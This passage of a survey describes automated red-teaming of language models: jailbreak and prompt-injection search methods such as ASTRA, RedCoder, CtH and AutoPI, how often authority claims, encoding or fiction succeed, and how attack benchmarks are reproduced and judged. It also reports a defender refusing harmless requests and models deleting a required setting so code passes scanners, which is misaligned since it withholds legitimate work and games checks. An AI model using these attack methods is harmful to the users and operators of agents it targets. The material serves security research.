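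To choose the next prompt, ASTRA starts at the top of each hierarchy and picks one branch at every level. For each branch it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters $s$ and $f$, the numbers of past successes and failures there, and follows the branch with the highest draw. The draws for a branch have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{s}{s+f}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{s f}{(s+f)^2 (s+f+1)}}$$

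Suppose one branch has produced one success and one failure, and another has produced 50 of each. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first branch therefore gets very high draws more often, and the search returns to it until the evidence is clearer.

ASTRA starts testing a particular target with the boundary cases and updates the map after each answer, which Xu and colleagues call spatial exploration. When the target refuses, ASTRA also asks why and compares the explanation with the reasons stronger models gave for refusing the same request. This is temporal exploration. Suppose a tutoring bot told not to give the answer to 7 × 8 refuses a word problem that needs that answer and is set in a shop, but explains that it can't discuss shops. The bot was right to refuse but gave the wrong reason, so it might answer the same problem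 without the shop. ASTRA looks for such mismatches and uses them to rewrite the request.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Xu and colleagues entered ASTRA in a competition for university teams. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) reports that five teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants, and that the two sides competed in a series of tournaments through multi-turn conversations. The defenders all started from the same custom model with 8 billion parameters. According to an announcement quoted by UC Santa Barbara, CodeGuru and expert human annotators identified the failures, and the metrics balanced security, variety of attacks and working code. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon also assessed over-refusal.

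These rules discourage defenders from refusing everything and attackers from repeating one trick. For the second edition, on software agents, Amazon's *Call for Proposals* also required attacking teams to supply simulated ordinary users, who would build applications with the defenders' assistants. Part of the attacking teams' score depended on how useful those applications were and how human the users seemed. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six more tournament rounds from March to August 2026 and a final in September.

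ASTRA won the attacking side in 2025. Its overall success rate was above 70% for eliciting malicious help and above 50% for eliciting vulnerable code. Against one defender, the team's simpler method succeeded 22% of the time in the second tournament, while ASTRA succeeded more than 90% of the time in the third. The comparison isn't controlled, because the defending teams could change their systems between tournaments. They were also anonymous, so Xu and colleagues had to match them across tournaments by the wording of their refusals.

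The paper claims that ASTRA finds 11% to 66% more issues than existing techniques, but its detailed comparisons are mostly with simpler searches or with versions of ASTRA that lack a component. One simulation compares ASTRA's spatial exploration with a bandit, a standard method for dividing attempts between options that have worked and options that need more testing. Spatial exploration found failures faster over the first 100 to 300 conversations, but the two methods had similar success rates after that. So the hierarchy seems to help more by reducing the number of attempts needed than by uncovering failures that the bandit would miss.

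Temporal exploration raised success rates by 6% to 39% in two practice rounds. It helped most against systems that revealed their reasoning and least against one that kept refusing after its first refusal, though that system also refused 51 of 122 harmless requests that followed a refusal. A later NeurIPS abstract for *ASTRA* reports success rates of 63.43% for security guidance and 70.46% for code across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet.

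ASTRA also shows how much an adaptive method depends on its success check. It couldn't run its whole panel on every answer during a tournament, so it used a small judge model to detect vulnerable code. On code from a system that screened prompts and answers, 90% of the judge's alarms were correct. On code from a system trained to reason about security policies before answering, only 20% were. A false alarm in a fixed test affects one result, but in ASTRA it also raises the estimated risk of a whole category and directs later prompts to it. Against one defender, ASTRA's success rate for vulnerable code was about 20% lower in the third tournament than in the second, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to the judge's mistakes.

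### RedCoder and strategies learned from conversation

ASTRA relies on a map that experts partly drew by hand. *REDCODER* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a catalogue only to set the goals, which were 170 coding tasks covering 43 CWE weaknesses, and let the attacker work out how to pursue them. An attacking model held practice conversations in which it tried to get vulnerable code from a defended model. Whenever a failed attempt led to a successful one, another model compared the two and stored a summary of what had changed as a strategy. Mo and colleagues then trained an attacker on the successful conversations. During a test, this attacker looks up the strategy that came from the situation most like the latest exchange.

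RedCoder got vulnerable code from four small models in 39% to 65% of conversations, compared with 9% to 24% when Mo and colleagues sent the tasks directly. The four other automated attacks they tested did worse than the direct request in 14 of 16 comparisons, so RedCoder's lead over them is weak evidence of its effectiveness. Many of the tasks name or describe the weakness they ask for, so they resemble PurpCode's explicit instructions more than ordinary requests.

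### Attackers that settle on what works

An attacker that learns from its successes has little reason to try anything else once a technique works. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss of variety in three training runs. The attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, received a reward only when an attack succeeded. The defender, Phi-4-mini, also trained as the attacks improved. Tava converted the attacks on each of 26 test behaviours into lists of numbers and averaged the distances between them. If $d_b$ is that average for behaviour $b$, then

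$$\text{diversity retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{after training})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{before training})}$$

After 24 updates, the three attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial variety, while their first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before falling, once to 166%. Tava decided when to stop after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the 75% threshold that counted as a loss, so the confidence intervals are less trustworthy than they look. Because every run used the same reward, the experiment can't show whether rewarding variety would have prevented the loss, or whether any training of this kind would have caused it.

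Damianakis and Psounis collect other evidence from 2026 that supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red narrowed to a small class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. In tests of a system called ASPIRE, a search that only built on past successes had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular form of structural spoofing. The general attacker could also have used that form, but evidently didn't use it enough.

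Narrowing also weakens defences that learn from the attacks. In one study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, developers trained a model on additional attacks that clustered around two templates. Attacks from a family the model hadn't seen in training then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

A search can learn which entries of a catalogue to combine. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a bandit algorithm to select from about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. In 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. The bandit algorithm succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to explore and 45.0% when set to exploit. The method blocked any combination that had already worked, so the algorithm couldn't raise its success rate by repeating one.

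Attackers that learn from rewards have another difficulty with hardened models, which is that they may never succeed at all. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, explain why this stops the learning. The training method has the attacker write $K$ texts for the same scenario and compares their results, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If each text succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of a useful comparison is

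$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

With ten texts and a success probability of 20%, this is about 89%. With a success probability of 0.1%, it is about 1%.

Yin and colleagues trained one attacker, CtH, against a series of increasingly robust targets. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attackers trained directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra never succeeded. CtH trained against GPT-5 nano, then Luna, then Terra, and succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of scenarios against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The increase in robustness from one target to the next had to be the right size. An attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini and then Luna reached only 1.4%, while one trained against GPT-5 nano and then Luna reached 87.5%.

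### How AutoPI works

AutoPI takes its starting points from a taxonomy, PIAtlas, and needs no training. Damianakis and Psounis, who also wrote PIAtlas, published it in November 2026. It has a generator, which writes the planted text, and a judge, which diagnoses failures. Both are the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, whatever the target. The coverage setting works through each scenario in three phases:

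1. It tries the benchmark's ready-made attack text once.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy. For each of 132 entries (the 131 sub-techniques of PIAtlas and one technique that has none), the generator reads the definition and writes one short text of that kind for the scenario.
3. It returns to the texts that failed and tries up to three new versions of each. The judge reads a record of what the agent did, picks a type of failure from a fixed list and adds one sentence of explanation. The generator uses this feedback but has to stay within the same sub-technique.

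That makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario. The search stops at the first success.

Suppose the goal is to make an assistant include the answer to 7 × 8 in a summary. One of the 132 texts might put the request in a foreign language. If the assistant ignored it, the judge might report that the assistant treated the request as part of the document. The generator would then write a different version, still in a foreign language. If all three new versions failed, the search would move on to the next sub-technique.

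AutoPI's judge does not suggest a remedy. The benchmark's own checker decides whether an attack succeeded, so the judge's mistakes can waste attempts but can't create false successes. In this respect, AutoPI's success counts are more reliable than ASTRA's.

Another setting skips the sweep and keeps rewriting the ready-made text, up to 600 times. Comparing it with the coverage setting shows what the taxonomy contributes.

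### Results on AgentDojo

The main experiment used AgentDojo's 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with CtH and two other attackers: PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before the attack, and AutoDojo, which has a language model improve its texts during the attack. When measuring success rates, they gave each attacker roughly the same amount of computing, including any training, except AutoDojo, which used about three times its share. They measured coverage in longer runs, in which the rival attackers had more than an equal share of computing.

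| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made text, one attempt | no | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep without refinement | no | 26 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, coverage setting | no | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the ready-made text | no | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | yes | 22 | 57.3% |
| CtH | yes | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | no | 21 | 62.2% (easier scenarios only) |

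CtH broke almost twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's coverage setting, but with two thirds as many techniques. More than 99% of its successful texts contained a claim of authority, and 95% contained an argument that the agent had an obligation. AutoPI's coverage setting succeeded with six techniques that none of the three rivals succeeded with, including encoding, switching language and fiction. The rivals succeeded with three techniques that AutoPI's coverage setting didn't.

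The two AutoPI settings show the same trade-off without any difference in training. Within a limit of 529 attempts, the setting that rewrites ready-made text broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the coverage setting broke 42.9% with 31. Damianakis and Psounis also say that AutoPI breaks more than 70% of the scenarios, but that figure combines the successes of both settings and took 1.75 times the computing.

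The list of techniques that worked is more informative than the list of those that didn't. Of the 132 entries, 54 appeared in no successful text. Some of these may not work on this target at all, but the search may have rarely tried others, because it stops at the first success in each scenario and tries most kinds of obfuscation late.

### Equal samples and the problem of circularity

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show different techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of the same size. If a technique appears in $n$ of an attacker's $N$ successes, the chance that it appears in a random sample of $k$ is

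$$1 - \binom{N-n}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and adding this up over all techniques gives the average number in a sample. A technique that appears only once has a chance of $k/N$. AutoPI's coverage setting broke about 400 scenarios, so such a technique turns up in roughly a quarter of samples of 98.

| Attacker | Techniques in all successes | In 98 successes | In 132 successes where the ready-made text fails |
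|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, coverage setting | 31 | 22.9 | 26.0 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 20.5 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 17.1 |

AutoPI still leads, but its advantage over PIMiner in samples of 98 is 2.5 techniques instead of nine. Several of AutoPI's 31 techniques must therefore be rare among its successes, and coverage counts these the same as techniques that worked often.

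The order reverses in very small samples. On IPI Arena, which contains the 41 scenarios from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, AutoPI's coverage setting broke 14 scenarios, PIMiner 16 and CtH 15. Samples of eight successes contained 16.9 techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for CtH and 8.8 for AutoPI. PIMiner's texts combine about five techniques each and AutoPI's fewer than two, so PIMiner accumulates technique labels faster. On AgentDojo, AutoPI leads only in samples of about 60 or more successes.

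Using PIAtlas both to write the attacks and to count their variety is circular, even with equal samples. A search that tries to produce one text for every entry on a list will naturally score well on a count of that list's entries. Damianakis and Psounis took two further precautions.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times, without knowing which attacker had written it or which sub-technique the attacker intended, and a label counted if it appeared at least twice. Only 73% of the successful texts from the sweep received the label for the intended sub-technique, so counting intended sub-techniques would have been misleading. The provider's safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's from the count. Coverage for both attackers may therefore be slightly understated.

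Damianakis and Psounis also took the precaution of measuring variety without using the taxonomy. They hid the specific goal in each text, used an encoding model to convert the texts into lists of numbers, and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many different texts a collection effectively contains. For 98 texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 98 if they are completely different. In samples of that size, AutoPI's coverage setting and PIMiner both scored 9.7, ahead of CtH at 5.9 and AutoDojo at 3.4. With a different encoding model, PIMiner scored higher than AutoPI. AutoPI led with both models only in scenarios where the ready-made text fails.

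When measured with the main encoding model, AutoPI's attacks are clearly more varied than those of CtH and AutoDojo, but its lead over PIMiner depends partly on using PIAtlas to measure variety. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated taxonomy would be a stronger test. AutoPI can use other taxonomies, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet run it with one.

### Results against Claude Haiku 5.5

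Damianakis and Psounis also tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 of the AgentDojo scenarios. AutoPI's coverage setting succeeded on six, and CtH and PIMiner succeeded on five each. AutoDojo could run 57 of the scenarios and succeeded on four, while AutoPI succeeded on six of the same 57. The 20% to 50% higher success rate reported for AutoPI in the paper is correct, but the difference is only one or two scenarios. Six successes out of 97 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 13% for the underlying rate, so the experiment can't reliably rank the attackers.

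The ready-made text alone broke four scenarios. AutoPI, which starts from that text, broke only two more after hundreds of further attempts per scenario. With those two, AutoPI's successful texts covered five of the six PIAtlas classes and nine techniques, compared with three classes and five techniques for the ready-made text. CtH covered four classes, PIMiner two and AutoDojo one. Two unfamiliar attacks may be more useful to a developer than another success with a familiar one, but the coverage figures are based on very few texts.

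### What the threat model leaves out

AutoPI's attacker has no access to the target's internal workings or system prompt, but it has the user's request and tailors each text to it. The generator also receives the document that will contain the text. After every attempt, the attacker is told whether it succeeded and can read the agent's tool calls and replies. It can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

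Someone who plants a note on a web page usually has none of this. They rarely know who will read the page or what the reader's assistant will be doing, and each failure could expose them. Damianakis and Psounis call the threat model deliberately permissive and say the results do not estimate the risk from real attackers. A result of 42.9% is the share of scenarios in which a well-informed and very persistent attacker found at least one text that worked, not the share of planted notes that would succeed.

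The results don't set an upper limit either. AutoPI uses one sub-technique at a time, although real attacks often combine several. The benchmark determines where the text goes, and AutoPI doesn't use programs that search for effective strings of characters. Damianakis and Psounis also left out the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

The main tests used no defences. Damianakis and Psounis then took one successful text for each scenario where either AutoPI setting had succeeded and retried it unchanged against three published defences. In the 351 scenarios that all three support, the texts succeeded 8.3% of the time against ROPE, 7.7% against Progent and 2.6% against DRIFT. An attacker that adapted to the defences would probably do better. The defences also lowered the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

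## What makes generated prompts repeatable

An adaptive method such as AutoPI writes new prompts for each target, so nobody can repeat its tests by downloading a list of prompts. A fixed list is easier to reuse, but the models it tests keep changing. Researchers can mean three different things when they call a test repeatable.

### Replay, regeneration and replication

Replay means sending the same prompts again, and regeneration means rerunning the procedure that produced them. Replication means reaching the same finding again, by any method. Any one of these can succeed when the other two fail.

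In the tutoring bot example, the bot has instructions not to give the answer to 7 × 8. A tester has a language model write 50 word problems that need the answer, and the bot gives it in 30 of them. A year later, the tester still has the 50 problems, so anyone can replay them, but nobody can regenerate them because the model that wrote them is no longer available. The finding doesn't replicate either, because the bot has been updated and now refuses all 50.

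If the tester had kept the generating program and model but lost the problems, a colleague could run the program and get 50 new ones, which would be regeneration without replay. If the bot then failed on only 12 of the new problems, perhaps because the model happened to write shorter stories this time, replication would fail too.

If only the written report survives, a second team can still replicate the first team's finding without using any of its prompts or programs. The second team might write its own word problems by hand and find that the bot gives the answer away much more often in a story than in reply to a plain question. A loosely stated finding, such as "Stories work better than plain questions", is far easier to replicate than "30 out of 50".

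### Sources of variation

| What can vary | What a study needs to record |
|---|---|
| Generating model | Exact version, its instructions, every prompt it wrote, and which ones the tester discarded |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seeds, length limits, software versions |
| Target | Exact version, system prompt, filters, hosting company, dates, all responses |
| Judge | Exact version, instructions, temperature, number of verdicts per response and the rule for combining them |
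| Search | Starting prompts, order, limit on attempts, stopping rule, a full log |

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same output. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested this by sending 20 harmless prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 13, ten times each to two commercial models. At temperature zero, the answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 58.5% of the time. A tester who records the settings but not the generated prompts may therefore be unable to recreate them.

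Recording which model generated the prompts also helps keep a test fair. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues excluded any model that had helped write the attacks from the targets. After testing, they found that they had included one by mistake, because the host served a compressed version of it under a slightly different name. They kept its results with a warning and plan to compare the underlying models instead of the names in future.

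Target models can change or become unavailable. Maple and colleagues selected ten, then lost access to two when the hosting company changed its catalogue. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that a popular jailbreak template failed on every request tried with two GPT models, probably because OpenAI had patched them against it. Under the rule for MLCommons' safety benchmark, given in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects how a system works from end to end makes it a different system.

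The judge adds variation even when the response stays the same. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two versions of Llama Guard for repeated verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if all the verdicts agreed. With the judge's temperature at zero, ten verdicts gave the same attack success rate as one, though repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. At a moderate temperature, requiring ten matching verdicts lowered the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. If a judge calls a borderline response a failure with probability $p$, the chance of $k$ such verdicts in a row is $p^k$, which is only 35% for $p = 0.9$ and $k = 10$. The stricter rule therefore changes what the study measures, so two studies' rates are comparable only if they use the same rule.

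Monteuuis and colleagues found that the target's temperature moved success rates by at most 18 points and never changed the ranking of attacks, so they consider it hardly worth reporting. That may be reasonable for ranking attacks, but a difference of 18 points matters to anyone trying to reproduce a success rate. Some of their larger swings come from an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points.

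An adaptive search is exposed to all of this because each verdict affects the next prompt. AutoPI also stops at the first success, so a different search order could credit different techniques. With a full log, a reader can replay the successful prompts, even if nobody can reproduce the search path.

Testers also choose which of an attack's many configurations to run. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in two families of attack, the best single configuration failed on some prompts that other configurations succeeded on. Maple and colleagues tried various configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. A study that does this should list the configurations it rejected, or the success rate it reports will look like the attack's typical performance.

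### Rebuilding published attacks

Research papers often leave out such details. *Jailbreak Foundry*, which appeared in February 2026, shows how far one can get without them. Its system turns a paper about a jailbreak into a working program with the help of three language models:

- The planner extracts the steps, prompts and default settings from the paper, and from the researchers' own code if they released any.
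- The coder writes the program and checks that it runs.
- The auditor compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends it back if anything is missing or different.

Every program uses the same test harness, shared code that sends the requests, keeps the logs and calls the judge. An attack took 28 minutes on average. The study rebuilt 30 attacks, eight of them from the text alone. It ran each under one setting from the original publication, with the same target and, where practical, the same judge. GPT-4o judged three attacks that people had judged originally.

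On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates. This average understates the differences because attacks that scored above their published rates offset those that scored below. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six differed by more than 10. The differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above.

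The system made an extra repair attempt when an attack scored more than 10 points below its published result, but not when an attack scored too high. These repairs cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average difference from the published results would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. One attack reached 88% against a published 68%, partly because the new program retried more persistently, which made the attack stronger but the reproduction less accurate.

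For five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the system worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when it also had the original code. The published average was 77.0%, so the code brought the result only slightly closer to the published figure, from 10.5 points below it to 9.3 points above.

The choice of planner also mattered. Replacing it with another model cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 46%, while removing the planner gave 94%. A simpler attack's success rate hardly changed. The largest shortfall was from 72% to 56%. In that case the program's logic already matched the original, and the remaining gap probably came from details such as message formatting and length limits. These details are easy to leave out of a paper because they don't look like part of the method.

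*Jailbreak Foundry* tests regeneration and replication, not replay. In one comparison, an original program and its rebuilt version worded their prompts differently, but both succeeded on the same two requests and failed on a third. Maple and colleagues ran a harder test, trying published attacks on newer models with their own judge, and sometimes could not reproduce the published success rates. They point out that some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request. An attack that regenerates well under its original conditions can therefore fail to replicate under new ones.

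### Whether to publish the prompts

The simplest way to let others rerun attack prompts is to publish them with the responses, verdicts and settings, as Chao and colleagues did in a public archive. Many earlier researchers had not shared their prompts, and a website that collected attack prompts had gone offline. Chao and colleagues argue that publication adds little risk because the code for most attacks was already public and most of the information the prompts were meant to elicit was available through search engines. They also expect developers to train models on the prompts, which they consider a benefit.

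The same training is a problem for a benchmark, because learning to recognise the test prompts can improve a model's score more than its security. Maple and colleagues add that developers can tune a model to satisfy a judge whose details are public.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer trained on a test, but they can compare a model's results on public and hidden prompts. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a comparison by CAISI, NIST's evaluation arm. DeepSeek V4 Pro was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but weaker on a hidden set that CAISI had committed to in advance. The comparison covered general capabilities, and the gap may have arisen because DeepSeek reported the benchmarks that suited its model. A cleaner comparison would use public and hidden prompts generated by the same procedure.

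The risk of misuse depends on the kind of prompt. A request for a function that looks up a user by name doesn't help an attacker, so testers who start from software weaknesses have little reason to keep their prompts private, except to prevent models from being trained on them. Jailbreak prompts are more dangerous, particularly for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

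### MLCommons: hidden prompts and controlled review

For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and an overall grade for each model. It withholds the test prompts, the attacks used, the code that applies them, the judge's component models and instructions, and each model's results by hazard and by type of attack. Maple and colleagues reason that a published result can't be withdrawn, so they assessed each item by the worst harm it could realistically do. They also withheld the detailed results because they had too few seed prompts and too many judging errors to give proper margins of error.

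The prompts are only partly secret for now. The 264 seed prompts come from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer could train on the seeds, though not on the transformed versions. Testing can also leak prompts, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it. This is one reason the first full version covers only open-weight models. According to Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*, Google DeepMind is piloting a set-up with MLCommons and others that hides the prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluators.

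This arguably gives up repeatability for ordinary readers, who can neither replay the test nor regenerate its prompts. They could still attempt replication by writing new prompts from the public taxonomy and checking a broad result, such as whether role-play succeeds more often than encoding. But if their results differed, they couldn't tell whether the attacks, the seeds or the judge caused the difference.

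Authorised reviewers can check much more, because MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scores for them. They could replay the test or recheck the verdicts on stored responses. Everyone else has to trust those reviewers, and the only review Maple and colleagues describe so far is a member organisation's review of the attack code. A report from an outside group that had rerun part of the test would be more convincing. MLCommons could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt set before testing. That would let a reviewer confirm later that nobody had changed the prompts, without revealing them to anyone else.

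### JBDistill: new prompts from the same procedure

Another answer is to accept that prompts become less effective over time and make them easy to replace. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with 200 harmful goals from an existing benchmark and runs published attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. Its method, JBDistill, then selects the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most of those four models and uses the same 500 to test every target. On ten other models, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool.

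Anyone with a copy of the 500 prompts can replay them. To renew the set, a tester reruns the pipeline with different random choices, or adds newer models and attacks. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the findings survive renewal by building a second set that shared no prompts with the first and comparing how the two sets ranked the ten models. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

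Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the number of pairs whose order differs between the two rankings. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the reported τ of 0.822 means that only four pairs changed order. Even this may overstate the disagreement, because 13 of the 45 pairs had overlapping confidence intervals on the first set, and the four may be among them.

JBDistill therefore supports regeneration but not replay between editions, and the ranking mostly replicates. Whether success rates also replicate is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues report only the ranking for the set without shared prompts. In a related check, they left one model family at a time out of the construction, and success rates on four related targets changed by at most 1.6 points.

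The experiment didn't test what happens after developers train on an old edition, though such training is the main reason for renewing the prompts. Both sets came from the same goals and attack methods, so a model trained on the first might recognise the methods and do well on the second while remaining vulnerable to other methods. Adding new attack methods would help, but a change in a model's score could then come from either the model or the new prompts.

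Testers could tell whether a change in failure rate came from the prompts or the model by keeping the old editions of the prompt set and running each new one alongside its predecessor on a few unchanged open-weight models. If those models fail 80% of the old prompts and 65% of the new ones, the new edition is easier for them. A similar drop for an updated commercial model would then be weak evidence that it had become more secure.

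## Deciding whether a response is a security failure

A failure rate depends on the success check as well as on the prompts and the target. Checks may give different verdicts on the same response because some are wrong or because they measure different things.

### Reading the code

Pattern matching, the simplest check, searches a response for particular text, such as a phrase that usually signals a refusal or a function that often makes code insecure. Static analysis examines a program's structure without running it. Bandit and Semgrep, two widely used analysers, mostly look for local patterns, such as a database command assembled from pieces of text. CodeQL can also trace data from one function to another, so it may detect that some of that text came from a search box.

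Rule-based checks take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same response. But they miss flaws that match no rule, and they flag risky-looking patterns that are harmless in context.

Bhatt and colleagues checked CyberSecEval's Insecure Code Detector, the set of rules that scores its coding tests, against 50 hand-labelled answers in each programming language. The detector's precision was 96%, so nearly everything it flagged was insecure, but its recall was 79%, so it missed about a fifth of the insecure answers. If those figures hold for the whole benchmark, the average rate of insecure code was about 36% (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79), not the reported 30%.

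Other analysers have done much worse. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers labelled 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, each only for the weakness its task targeted. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared Semgrep and Bandit alerts with the verdicts of three benchmarks, counting only programs that worked.

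| Check | Compared with | Programs that were insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (Firouzi and Ghafari) | Human labels | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| Semgrep (Firouzi and Ghafari) | Human labels | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| Flagged by both (Firouzi and Ghafari) | Human labels | 39% | 76% | 30% |
| Semgrep and Bandit on RiskyPy (Lunghi and colleagues) | A judge | 46% to 58% | 48% to 61% | 80% to 94% |
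| Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus (Lunghi and colleagues) | Security tests | 62% to 87% | 75% to 83% | 4% to 6% |
| Semgrep and Bandit on BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash only (Lunghi and colleagues) | Working exploits | 41% | 39% | 32% |

An analyser's precision is meaningful only when compared with the share of all programs that are insecure. On BaxBench, 39% of the flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 41% of all the working ones, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable. Recall was high on RiskyPy because the benchmark kept only tasks that drew alerts, but the analysers still flagged secure and insecure programs almost equally often.

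Totals can hide these errors. Semgrep passed 60% of the programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's set, and the reviewers passed 61%. But nearly half of the programs that Semgrep flagged were secure, and it missed nearly half of the vulnerable ones, so the mistakes largely cancelled out in the total.

The Insecure Code Detector's better figures are probably partly due to how Bhatt and colleagues made their tests. They started from code that the detector's own rules had flagged, so the answers were likely to contain flaws that those rules can recognise. They were also looking for insecure practices, whether or not anyone could exploit them. Narrow rules can work well. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reuses CodeQL queries from an earlier benchmark, some of them written for particular scenarios, and reports that manual inspection had found one false positive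 and one false negative. It still describes its security score as a proxy. CodeQL's general rules are less dependable. In an example from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), neither the default rules nor an extended set found the flaw in a program that ran system commands unsafely.

### Running the code

Santos de Moura and colleagues note that early security benchmarks used static detection, while recent ones run the code. A functional test of the user lookup would try an ordinary name, and a security test would try a name designed to change the database command.

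*SECODEPLT* (2024), a benchmark also known as SecCodePLT, reports that GPT-4o looked almost perfectly secure on CyberSecEval's requests about weak random number generators. But the code it wrote contained no random number generation, so a rule that looks for weak generators had nothing to detect. A judge rated only 68% of CyberSecEval's Python prompts as relevant to security, and 42% as detailed enough to reproduce the risky function.

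For each Python scenario in SecCodePLT, people wrote a task description, a vulnerable solution, a repaired solution, and functional and security tests. A language model then reworded the tasks and changed details such as variable names, producing up to ten versions of each scenario. A version stays in the benchmark only if both solutions pass the functional tests and only the repaired one passes the security tests. The C and C++ tasks come from real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it. The benchmark inserts the model's function into the original project, recompiles the project, and runs it on that input and on harmless ones. The revised edition also covers Java and has about 5,900 samples in 44 weakness categories.

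In the original Python edition, GPT-4o did best of the four models, writing secure code about 55% of the time. A reminder about the relevant risk improved results by about 30% on tasks graded by rules, but only by about 10% on tasks graded by running tests on the code. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but a reminder may help a model avoid a forbidden pattern more than it helps it write a program that withstands an attack.

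Tests can also miss flaws. They cover only the inputs that somebody prepared, so a model that avoids the original flaw but introduces another may pass. Some weaknesses don't show in a program's behaviour. For example, the output of a weak random number generator can look random, so SecCodePLT uses a rule to check for that weakness. Researchers usually treat test results as the correct answer, so they seldom measure how often the tests are wrong. SecCodePLT's validation shows that its tests can tell a known vulnerable program from a known repaired one, but it doesn't give an error rate for the programs that models write.

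A program can also pass a security test because it doesn't work. BaxBench attacks complete web applications, which must accept connections from outside their own container. Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's alerts to models as they wrote code, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first, and the attacks could no longer connect. The study also tried having the model repair its code until Bandit raised no alerts. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this reduced the share of applications that were successfully attacked from 32.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share that worked from 65.9% to 2.4%.

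Because exploit tests are resource-intensive, *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) reserves them for the most suspicious programs. Analysers and a language model first examine the code to identify these programs, and an agent then tries to exploit them inside a container. The aim is to find code that Semgrep and Bandit don't flag but that fails when attacked.

### Secure code that does not work

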